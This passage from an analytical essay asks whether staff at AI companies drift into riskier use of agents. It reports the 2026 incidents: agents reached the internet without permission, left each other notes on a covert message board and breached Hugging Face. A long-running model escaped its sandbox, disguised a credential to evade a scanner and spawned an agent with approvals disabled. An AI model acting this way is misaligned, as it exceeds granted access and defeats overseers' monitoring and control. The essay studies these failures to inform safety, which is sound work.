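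A decisive study would ask the same engineers every few months to estimate the chance that an agent will take a specified harmful action in a certain kind of session. It would compare their estimates with the measured rate in a large set of sessions that people had searched thoroughly for such actions. To deal with self-selection, researchers could assign some engineers to start using the agent now and others, equally skilled, three months later. They would also have to include both staff who read the incident log and staff who don't.

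As people gain experience, their estimates will fall below the measured rate if the familiarity hypothesis is right, and move toward it if the rival explanation is right. The second result would be a good reason for a company to give experienced staff more discretion over their agents.

None of these studies made this comparison for staff or customers. The closest study of behavior is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had answered. But it measured a decline within one session, not over months, and it didn't ask the testers how dangerous they thought the agent was. Anthropic could adapt it by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in its own engineers' sessions, with their general consent, and comparing the share they catch with how long they have used Claude Code. Since most staff now use auto mode, the classifier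 would have to allow the planted commands, and the engineers would have to find them in the finished work.

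## Does commitment to the company's mission make drift more likely?

The nuclear plant workers who trusted top management also considered nuclear power safer, so people's confidence in a machine may depend partly on their confidence in the people who run it. AI companies give their staff more of a mission to believe in than most employers do. OpenAI's founding mission is to benefit humanity, and according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. The mission hypothesis is that such beliefs make staff more willing to accept risks they would otherwise question, including giving their agents wider authority.

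Commitment to the mission is different from commitment to the company. An engineer who wants powerful AI to turn out well may think her employer has the best chance of achieving that, and then a rule that slows the company seems to slow the mission too. If she stops believing that, the same commitment could make her a harsh critic of the company.

### The less careful rival

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity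 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Staff who believe their company is safer than its rival can make a plausible argument for taking shortcuts to stay ahead. Suppose they believe that the risk of disaster is 10% if their company leads and 20% if its rival does, and that each has an even chance of leading. The overall risk is 15%. A shortcut, such as letting agents change training code without review, would raise the risk under their company's lead to 11% but also raise its chance of leading to 60%. By their estimate, the overall risk falls to 14.6%, so the shortcut looks like the responsible choice. Then the rival takes a shortcut of its own, which makes the race even again and raises the risk under its lead to 21%. The overall risk is now 16%. Another such round raises it to 17%, although each of the company's own shortcuts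 seemed to reduce it.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how comparison with a rival can lower a standard, much as NASA's comparisons with earlier O-ring damage did. Staff who judge their precautions against a competitor's can remain more cautious than the competitor and still become far less cautious than they were at the start.

In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) predicted that employees who identify strongly with their organization would be more willing to act unethically for its benefit, such as by misleading customers. In their two field studies, strong identification was associated with more of this behavior only among employees who also believed firmly in repaying good treatment. Later research has generally found a positive but modest link between identification and such behavior.

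Competition may strengthen the link between commitment and drift. *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win* (Chen, Chen and Sheldon, 2016) found that workers in China and the United States who identified more with their organization did more unethical things for it, partly because they found ways to excuse the behavior. This pathway was stronger when they saw more competition in their industry. A final experiment with imagined scenarios gave similar results.

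That is close to what Coxon described, but much of this research relies on employees' self-reports, and it concerns acts they can recognize as wrong. An engineer who gives an agent more access probably doesn't think she is doing anything wrong. The research therefore supports the idea that loyalty and rivalry loosen people's judgment more than it supports any prediction about agents' permissions.

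Coxon's evidence is also limited. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

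Staff who reason this way still see the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers had come to see the eroded seals as acceptable, but Hubinger does not see extinction that way. If he and his colleagues are taking a bad risk, they are doing so knowingly, which is closer to how the presidential commission saw NASA's managers.

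Fear of catastrophe may make smaller risks harder to act on. An engineer who has accepted a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe to stay ahead may find it hard to delay a project over a one-in-10,000 chance that an agent leaks a password. No study has tested this.

### Speed as a duty

If a company's models will cure diseases, every delay harms people who could have been cured sooner. Safety can also become a reason to hurry. Nolan reports that executives at both companies hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just expressed the same idea in a blog post. In that post he also called it risky to race toward models that build their own successors and favored slowing down.

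An engineer who shares the company's mission may feel guilty about time spent reading an agent's commands. NASA's production pressure came largely from outside, whereas staff who believe in speed put the pressure on themselves and have no manager to argue with about it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called a related habit "moral justification", in which people present harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose and so avoid blaming themselves for it. Researchers such as Chen and his coauthors study this habit, along with other ways of excusing oneself, as moral disengagement.

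Kalra and Paddock's argument about self-driving cars suggests that the case for speed is sometimes right. But their argument weighs a measurable benefit against a measurable risk. A general belief that faster is better gives staff a reason to oppose every pause, including pauses to measure the risk.

In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left the company in February 2026, praised his colleagues' integrity, kindness, and willingness to make difficult decisions. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organization, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not specify the pressures, and he said that confidentiality agreements kept him from sharing two internal documents with more detail. His letter suggests that good intentions don't remove the pressure, but he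 doesn't claim that they create it.

### "We are the careful ones"

A group that thinks of itself as careful might check less, either because it feels its good record entitles it to or because it credits that record to its own skill.

Psychologists call the first of these moral licensing. In one experiment, Monin and Miller (2001) gave people a chance to reject sexist statements. Those who did were later more willing to say that a job in a male-dominated field suited a man better. By analogy, an engineer who spent the morning on safety research might feel entitled to skip a review in the afternoon.

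Moral licensing has a poor replication record. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) tried three times, once with 940 participants, to reproduce a different licensing study, in which people who had written about their own good traits gave less to charity or cooperated less. All three attempts failed. A 2015 meta-analysis by three of the same researchers pooled 91 studies and found a small to moderate average effect, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this publication bias, one method left a small effect and another left essentially none. Moral licensing is therefore weak support for the mission hypothesis.

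Overconfidence after success is a more plausible explanation for drift. In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued that managers usually credit success to themselves or their organization rather than to luck. Members then grow more confident in their own abilities and in existing procedures, which they trust to warn them of any serious trouble. The article interprets a single disaster, a weakness it shares with the other theories of drift. But it assumes only that people misread the reasons for a good record, not that they feel entitled to misbehave.

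A company known for caution can easily make that mistake, because it can credit its caution for every month without an accident. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture, and that talking to its technical staff can be very different from talking to people at other AI companies, because they show more understanding and responsibility. He has also met people there who don't share that culture, and he paraphrases their attitude as "we will muddle through because we are better at operational excellence" than their rivals.

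His account relies on conversations he selected and recalled from memory, and he already held strong views about how hard the problem is. Still, if he had set out to find carelessness, he would have had little reason to credit Anthropic with a stronger culture than its rivals. The overconfident people he describes trust the company's competence more than its moral purpose, which fits Starbuck and Milliken's explanation better than moral licensing.

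### When doubters leave

A company can become more confident without anyone in it changing their mind. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations attract and select people who resemble those already there, and that people who don't fit tend to leave. Suppose 20 of a team's 100 members have serious doubts about the company's practices. If 10 of them leave and only 2 of the others do, the share of doubters falls from 20% to about 11%. The team's next decision about agents will meet less resistance, and the remaining members may take that as a sign that the decision is sound.

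OpenAI has closed whole teams as well as losing individual staff. In May 2024 the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, left within days of each other, and the company folded the team into its other research. Later that year OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team, and its senior adviser Miles Brundage resigned after more than six years at the company, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI dissolved a seven-person team responsible for keeping its work true to its founding mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up". Some members moved to other jobs in the company, so these closures don't show how many doubters left.

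The people who stay may also learn to say less. In an interview with Fortune (2024), former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust that its work requires. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks the reasons the three say they were given are so weak that they were probably a pretext. He adds that a *Wall Street Journal* report traced the firings to a leak investigation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee with doubts might well become quieter in either case.

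Economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives a reason to expect commitment to make drift less likely. Hirschman argues that loyal members who disagree with an organization's direction put off leaving, and that while they stay they have a stronger motive to complain and push for change.

### From Jan Leike to David Robinson

Leike, one of the two Superalignment leaders, made the best-known early accusation. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat" to products, and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. The statement is more than two years old and does not cover how staff use agents today. But he closed by asking the employees who stayed to "feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their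 work called for. This appeal bears on the hypothesis because he thought that staff who took the mission more seriously would be more careful.

Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. In his essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he blamed the company's way of thinking more than any single decision. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wrote that the moment called for a humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence".

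Robinson was making Starbuck and Milliken's argument, having watched the process from inside. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had helped airplanes fly safely or nuclear reactors run without melting down. If OpenAI had no such people, it lacked the staff best placed to recognize normalization of deviance.

Robinson said little about devotion to the mission. He blamed optimism and haste, which are also common at companies without such a mission. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it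 needs to slow down.

Achiam had left OpenAI in July. In a response that Mowshowitz reproduces, he agreed that safety engineering from other fields had not taken enough root in AI, calling this core of the critique "substantial and correct." He described Robinson as sober and productive, and not someone who had arrived with fixed opinions about extinction. He also argued that practices good enough for the models of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. On that view, the same habits became dangerous because the models improved, and OpenAI's culture need not have decayed.

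### The dispute over iterative deployment

Much of the argument about Robinson's essay concerned iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing systems step by step and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. OpenAI explained the idea in a 2025 post, excerpted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company wrote that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, which it could only practice for. It now expected a series of gradually better systems, so the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. OpenAI said the older view had made it more cautious than its systems' abilities warranted, as when it withheld GPT-2, an early language model.

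Fortune (2025) reports that Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history and argued that the post tilted the company toward releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The burden of proof had shifted the same way at NASA. By the eve of the Challenger launch, the Thiokol engineers who were worried about the cold had to show that it was unsafe to fly.

Robinson complained that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted from TechCrunch in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He added that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company would have learned this through that process.

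Brundage had helped spread the term but now regretted it, and thought it had given "license to sloppiness". He accepted that companies have to learn some things from experience, but objected to their shipping systems with flaws they already know about when this speeds up shipping and not learning.

His line separates authorized expansion from normalization of deviance fairly well. A company that releases a system to find out how it fails, then tightens the limits, is learning from failure. If it releases a known fault again because the last release went well enough, it is doing what NASA did with eroded seals. OpenAI can cite pauses as evidence that it is learning from failure, and Robinson can cite growing failures as evidence that it is normalizing deviance.

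Robinson and roon disagree about whether failures will stay small enough to learn from. Roon's defense holds if the warning comes before an irreversible disaster. Robinson doubted that it would, and wanted nuclear-style redundancy in place beforehand. The same question applies to agents inside the company, where an engineer can restore a deleted folder but can't make a leaked password secret again.

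### Staff accounts from November

By late November, current employees as well as former ones had doubts. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most capable internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

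OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

One proposal under debate was to reserve the most powerful models for internal use. This would protect the public from some risks, but staff would be the only people working with the most dangerous systems, and their own permissions would be a main safeguard. Nothing in the report indicates that the employees who feared a public release also wanted tighter limits on the agents they used.

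Mills's sources are anonymous, and people who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. The sources' view of executives also seems to conflict with Marks's statement that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers.

### Staff who objected

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter suggests that commitment doesn't simply make people uncritical. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it when it launched in July 2026, and Nolan puts the number at over 1,300 by September. The signers, who included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, asked for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Many were asking their own employers to slow down, which someone who treated the company's lead as the mission would be unlikely to do.

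Some objectors also gave up money by leaving. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he kept equity in OpenAI. Others had less to lose. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026), quotes commenters who wanted everyone who quits on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and how much they had sold. That is a fair question about motive, but a researcher who is already rich can still be right about the risk. People who stay have money at stake too, since they could lose a great deal if a departure alarms investors.

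Protest has changed some company decisions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that researchers had criticized. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting some state bills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi and Wiblin both attribute the staff's influence to companies' fear of losing the best researchers, who are hard to replace. Wiblin adds that many people inside the companies sincerely want to do the right thing.

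The resignations also did not silence the doubters who stayed. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still employed at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz describes Coxon's departure as the tipping point for others to speak. These events fit Hirschman's account better than Schneider's, although they cover only a few months.

People who resign or sign letters are not a representative sample of those who stay. Those who resign include the people who disagreed most, and some may remember the company as worse than it was because they need to justify leaving. Those who stay include people who are content or ambitious, and worried people who think they can do more from inside. Many people signed the letter, but the companies employ far more, and the rest may have agreed with it, disagreed with it, or never read it.

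### Which way the evidence points

The evidence leans toward a limited version of the mission hypothesis. Staff who believe their company is more careful than its rivals probably become more willing to accept risks on its behalf, especially when they feel they are in a race. Research on identification and competition supports this, as does the testimony of Coxon and Marks, one of whom left and one of whom stayed. Confidence in this conclusion should be low to moderate, because the research concerns recognizable wrongdoing and the testimony concerns the pace of development.

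The broader claim that commitment to the mission itself makes people careless has little support. Leike, Coxon and Sharma all based their objections on the purpose that had brought them to the work, and the letter's signers asked for more caution. Commitment to the mission seems to push people toward the race if they still trust the company to serve that mission, and toward protest if they don't.

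Neither version has been tested directly on agents. Almost everyone at Anthropic was using auto mode by July, the month of the letter, so some of the people asking the industry to slow down were very probably using it too. That isn't hypocrisy, but it shows that strong views about frontier AI need not affect what someone lets an agent do in everyday work. A researcher could learn more by asking volunteers how much they trust their company and how worried they are about AI, then comparing their answers with the permissions they have granted to agents.

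## Do the events of 2026 show drift, or something else?

Experiments, surveys and older accidents suggest that drift at AI companies is plausible. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had broken into real computer systems during testing. These incidents, and the companies' changes to their own rules, make it possible to look for drift in what the companies did.

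### The argument that AI companies are drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the organizations building AI are predisposed to drift toward failure, however capable their models become. They find four conditions in both past disasters and AI development: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from past success, and the erosion of independent oversight. False assurance arises when people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Oversight erodes when a regulator comes to collaborate with an industry more than check it.

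Besides the Challenger accident, they examine the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which began when a valve stuck open. The operators had long improvised around small faults without reporting them, because they could not treat every fault as a crisis. When several faults combined in a way their training hadn't covered, they misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor, and the information that would have helped never reached the people who could have acted on it.

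The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel to an agent that gains authority step by step. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software, MCAS, to push the plane's nose down in rare situations. During development, engineers gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, was supposed to oversee. One plane crashed in 2018 and another in 2019 after faulty sensor data triggered the software.

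Barkett and colleagues argue that in AI, the pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. Each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter limits on the next. Safety researchers and product teams work separately, so a warning may not influence the people who decide on a release. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing helped to certify its own planes.

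"Erosion" is probably the wrong word for that last condition, because outside oversight of AI was never strong. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most powerful models. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for its July incident.

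The lack of a mature standard is also a problem for the theory. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that in AI, practices that would count as deviant in an older industry can become the standard. Researchers can still look for drift in the rules each company sets for itself, such as a rule that agents must not access the internet during a test.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of drift, because the full record of a drift exists only after the disaster it leads to. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their policies, which is consistent with normalization but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. Warning signs are also harder to identify in AI. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behavior by an AI model is a warning sign at all. And AI companies know far more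 about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't prevent normalization while the structures that produce it remain, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### A test for drift

One suggested way to partly distinguish drift from learning before a disaster is to compare successive versions of a company's safety policies with the events around them. A company that is learning should revise its rules after it gets new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance should revise them after competitive events.

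Suppose a company stops requiring a person to review every change that agents make to its training code. If it had just planted errors in the code and found that an automated reviewer caught more of them than people did, the company was learning. Normalization is the more likely explanation if a rival had just released a better model and nobody had new evidence about the reviewer.

Barkett and colleagues also predict the direction of change. Under normalization, the rules should become more permissive and make more allowance for competition, while under learning, companies should qualify or strengthen the thresholds at which safeguards apply. A change's direction and its cause can suggest different answers, as when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions. Loosening a default suggests normalization, but Anthropic could point to an experiment in which most testers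 had approved a dangerous command, which suggests learning.

Some events also fit both sides of the test. When a rival releases a much stronger model, for example, a company both faces more pressure to hurry and learns something about what such models can do.

The test for drift needs a long series of revisions to the rules, and it can't explain a failure that occurred while the rules stayed the same. An agent might escape from a test environment because the people who had seen a warning worked on another team, or because nobody had installed a basic safeguard. To choose between those explanations, one has to find out who knew what and whether the safeguard had ever been in place.

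### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate, but they used an internal software service as a message board to leave each other notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates on which staff noticed something, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert from June.

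| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, and staff closed a known security hole and later rebuilt the service |
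| About July 8 | Staff restarted the evaluations, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 19 | Another alert led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the evaluations |
| July 20 | Staff connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data.

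These events look like the cycle Vaughan described at NASA, because staff repeatedly found signs of danger and the work went on. But NASA's engineers knew about earlier damage and judged new damage against it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. If so, they can't have come to accept that warning sign. One team had safety information that another needed, and nobody seems to have hidden it, which is structural secrecy. Rebuilding the service accidentally wiped the message board, so the warning sign disappeared before those leaders had to judge it.

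The June 27 decision is the best candidate for normalization, because the responders knew about the message board and the evaluation continued. OpenAI's account does not give the on-call staff's reasons. They may have seen agents do similar things before without harm, or they may have believed the problem was contained.

Staff may also have expected a hacking test to set off alarms. Newport, a computer scientist who blames the incident on OpenAI's sloppiness, points out that systems in this test are designed to get around internet restrictions and break into servers. Vaughan found a similar difficulty in recognizing warning signs among the shuttle's many anomalies. Someone new to the job could have dismissed the alert because they expected alarms, even if what the group accepted had not gradually changed.

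Outsiders have not been able to check whether the events show drift. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a 91-page analysis, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. They concentrated on how the agents had collaborated, and their review does not cover the decisions that matter most for a theory of drift, which were made in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

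Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, regard the incident as primarily a security failure. They argue that known methods of control, meaning safeguards outside the model itself, would have prevented it, as would existing norms of organizational governance. OpenAI's account supports them on control. The company monitored agents' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most staff use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though the company may have improved that system using what it learned from the investigation.

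OpenAI used weaker safeguards because it wanted to find out what its models could do, and a model that refuses dangerous tasks would seem less capable than it is. But this doesn't explain the missing monitors, since a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm would not have lowered the agents' scores.

A security failure can result from drift. This one would be a clear example if OpenAI had once monitored these evaluations and stopped because nothing ever happened. But its account suggests that it had extended monitoring to training runs and coding agents and not yet to these tests, so the lack of monitoring looks more like a precaution it had never taken than one it had abandoned.

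The events can also be explained without drift. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic failure is inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* applies this idea to the incident and compares it with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control and infected about 10% of the machines on the early internet. The comparison is weak on timing, because the worm spread within hours, whereas OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in.

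The investigation of the worm may be more instructive. A commission at Cornell University, where the student was enrolled, observed that he had worked in a culture without clear security norms or reporting policies. Since the events of 2026, OpenAI has written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the earlier rules were vague. Staff can make a bad decision without drifting from a standard if they never had a clear one.

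Barkett and colleagues' test adds little here because the published accounts do not mention a deadline or a rival's release behind the decisions of June 27 and July 5, though OpenAI may have omitted them. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the incident, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* ties this to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might have critical hacking abilities. That counts as learning, but an organization that had been drifting for years would also tighten its rules after a public accident, so the response doesn't show whether OpenAI had been drifting.

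Overall, structural secrecy and missing precautions explain more of the events of 2026 than normalization does. That judgment rests mostly on OpenAI's own account, and the reasons behind the June 27 decision could change it.

### OpenAI's long-running model

On July 20, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different problem, with an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. In one evaluation, it had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

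OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access. By Barkett and colleagues' test, this counts as learning, since the company tightened its rules after getting new safety information. Restoring access also comes close to authorized expansion, because OpenAI could say what had gone wrong, what it had changed and how it had tested the changes.

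OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying only a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and they caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged the actions the safeguards missed to be low-severity. In one of them, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. The rating may be fair, since the damage would have been limited to one machine. But if OpenAI gave it because the command failed, it was treating a near miss as a success, as the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's study did.

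Normalization could start with these safeguards. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and says it has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt less without weakening them. It also reports no serious circumvention since access resumed, but that covers only several weeks and a limited group of users. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. A user who has seen many false alarms could start to approve by reflex, as people did with permission prompts.

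OpenAI also observes that each step an agent takes can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Similarly, a manager who reviews each new exception to an agent's permissions separately could miss the total change.

Judging by the dates, one part of OpenAI seems to have learned faster than another. Access resumed several weeks before July 20, so when the company restarted its hacking evaluations around July 8, some staff had already watched a persistent model break out of a sandbox and had probably built a monitor in response. Yet OpenAI ran those evaluations without its monitors of agents' reasoning. Either the people running them hadn't learned of the lesson, which would be structural secrecy again, or they knew about it and thought it didn't apply, which would be closer to false assurance.

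### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April.

If misconfiguration was the cause, this was simply a security failure. In that case, staff meant to keep the models away from real systems but set up the tests wrongly. Their standard stayed the same, and nobody chose to widen the models' authority. Normalization would require staff to have noticed the models reaching real systems and come to accept it. The delay of about three months is consistent with that, but equally consistent with nobody having noticed.

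Practical drift is also possible. Anthropic may have had a written procedure for checking that a test was sealed off, and staff may have stopped following it after many tests without trouble. The misconfiguration would then be the last step in a longer process. To find out, one would need to compare what the procedure required in April with what staff were doing by then.

Barkett and colleagues' test can't be applied here because no rule is known to have changed before the disclosure. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and that admission may have prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. If so, Anthropic was learning from another company's accident.

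Axios reports that Meta made a similar disclosure in the weeks after the attack. Similar failures at three companies in one year are less likely to stem from any one company's history. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the industry as a whole neglected control. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

The precautions may also have stayed much the same while the models changed, as Achiam argued about OpenAI. The company's account of its long-running model supports this. Earlier models stopped at the limits of a sandbox and returned to the user, while the new one often kept looking for a way out. A sandbox with a few undiscovered flaws was good enough for models that didn't search for them. The danger may therefore have grown without the AI companies accepting weaker precautions, unlike at NASA, where the joint stayed much the same and people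 accepted more damage to it. In both cases, a good record gave people little reason to check again.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Barkett and colleagues designed their test for documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company commits to as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version of the policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

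Of the four cases, only this one clearly counts as normalization under the test. Anthropic loosened the rule, and whether the company pauses now depends partly on its competitors.

The revision fits Vaughan's theory less well. NASA's managers believed they were applying their standard, while Anthropic knew it was changing a rule and published the change. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" model, in which people consciously weigh the costs and benefits of violating a safety norm. A company that drops a pledge because its rivals might get ahead is also weighing costs and benefits, though it may do so for moral reasons. The test is based on what a revision follows, so it can't distinguish unnoticed drift from a deliberate concession to competition.

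It is debatable whether the revision was authorized expansion. The people entitled to change the policy did so openly, but to count as authorized expansion, the change would also need evidence that the reason for the original pledge no longer held. If Anthropic made the pledge because a powerful model without safeguards is dangerous, a competitor's progress is irrelevant. If it wanted to reduce the danger from AI overall, the reason may have weakened, according to the argument about less careful rivals that Coxon described among Anthropic's staff. But that argument could justify any number of further concessions, because there will nearly always be a rival close behind.

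Anthropic's February revision is one observation in favor of normalization, which isn't enough to establish a trend. The new version is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, which could make the company's decisions easier to check. Barkett and colleagues propose coding every revision of such policies across the leading companies and comparing the results with competitive events and safety incidents, but nobody has done this yet.

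### Test environments and everyday permissions

These cases are weaker evidence about everyday permissions than their prominence suggests. Only the case of OpenAI's long-running model involved staff using an agent for their own work. At Hugging Face and in Anthropic's evaluations, the agents were taking tests, and no engineer had clicked through a permission prompt or widened a setting to let them out. Anthropic's pledge concerned the development of its models and did not govern what an engineer lets Claude do in her own project.

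OpenAI's monitors covered most of its staff's coding agents but none of the agents taking the test. The Hugging Face incident is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's engineers had become careless with their own agents. It may show that the company was watching ordinary work more closely than work it believed to be sealed off.

The incidents affect everyday permissions indirectly. An engineer who lets an agent run overnight in a sandbox is relying on the sandbox to limit what it can reach. The agents in the Hugging Face test gained far more access than anyone had granted them. If her agent can do the same, she may have judged correctly how much authority to give it and still be wrong about what it can reach.

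An agent can also increase its own autonomy. In one of the sessions that OpenAI replayed, the model started a second coding agent with approval prompts switched off, although the task didn't require it. Records of what staff have permitted would not show such a change, so a study of drift based only on them would underestimate how much autonomy agents have.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

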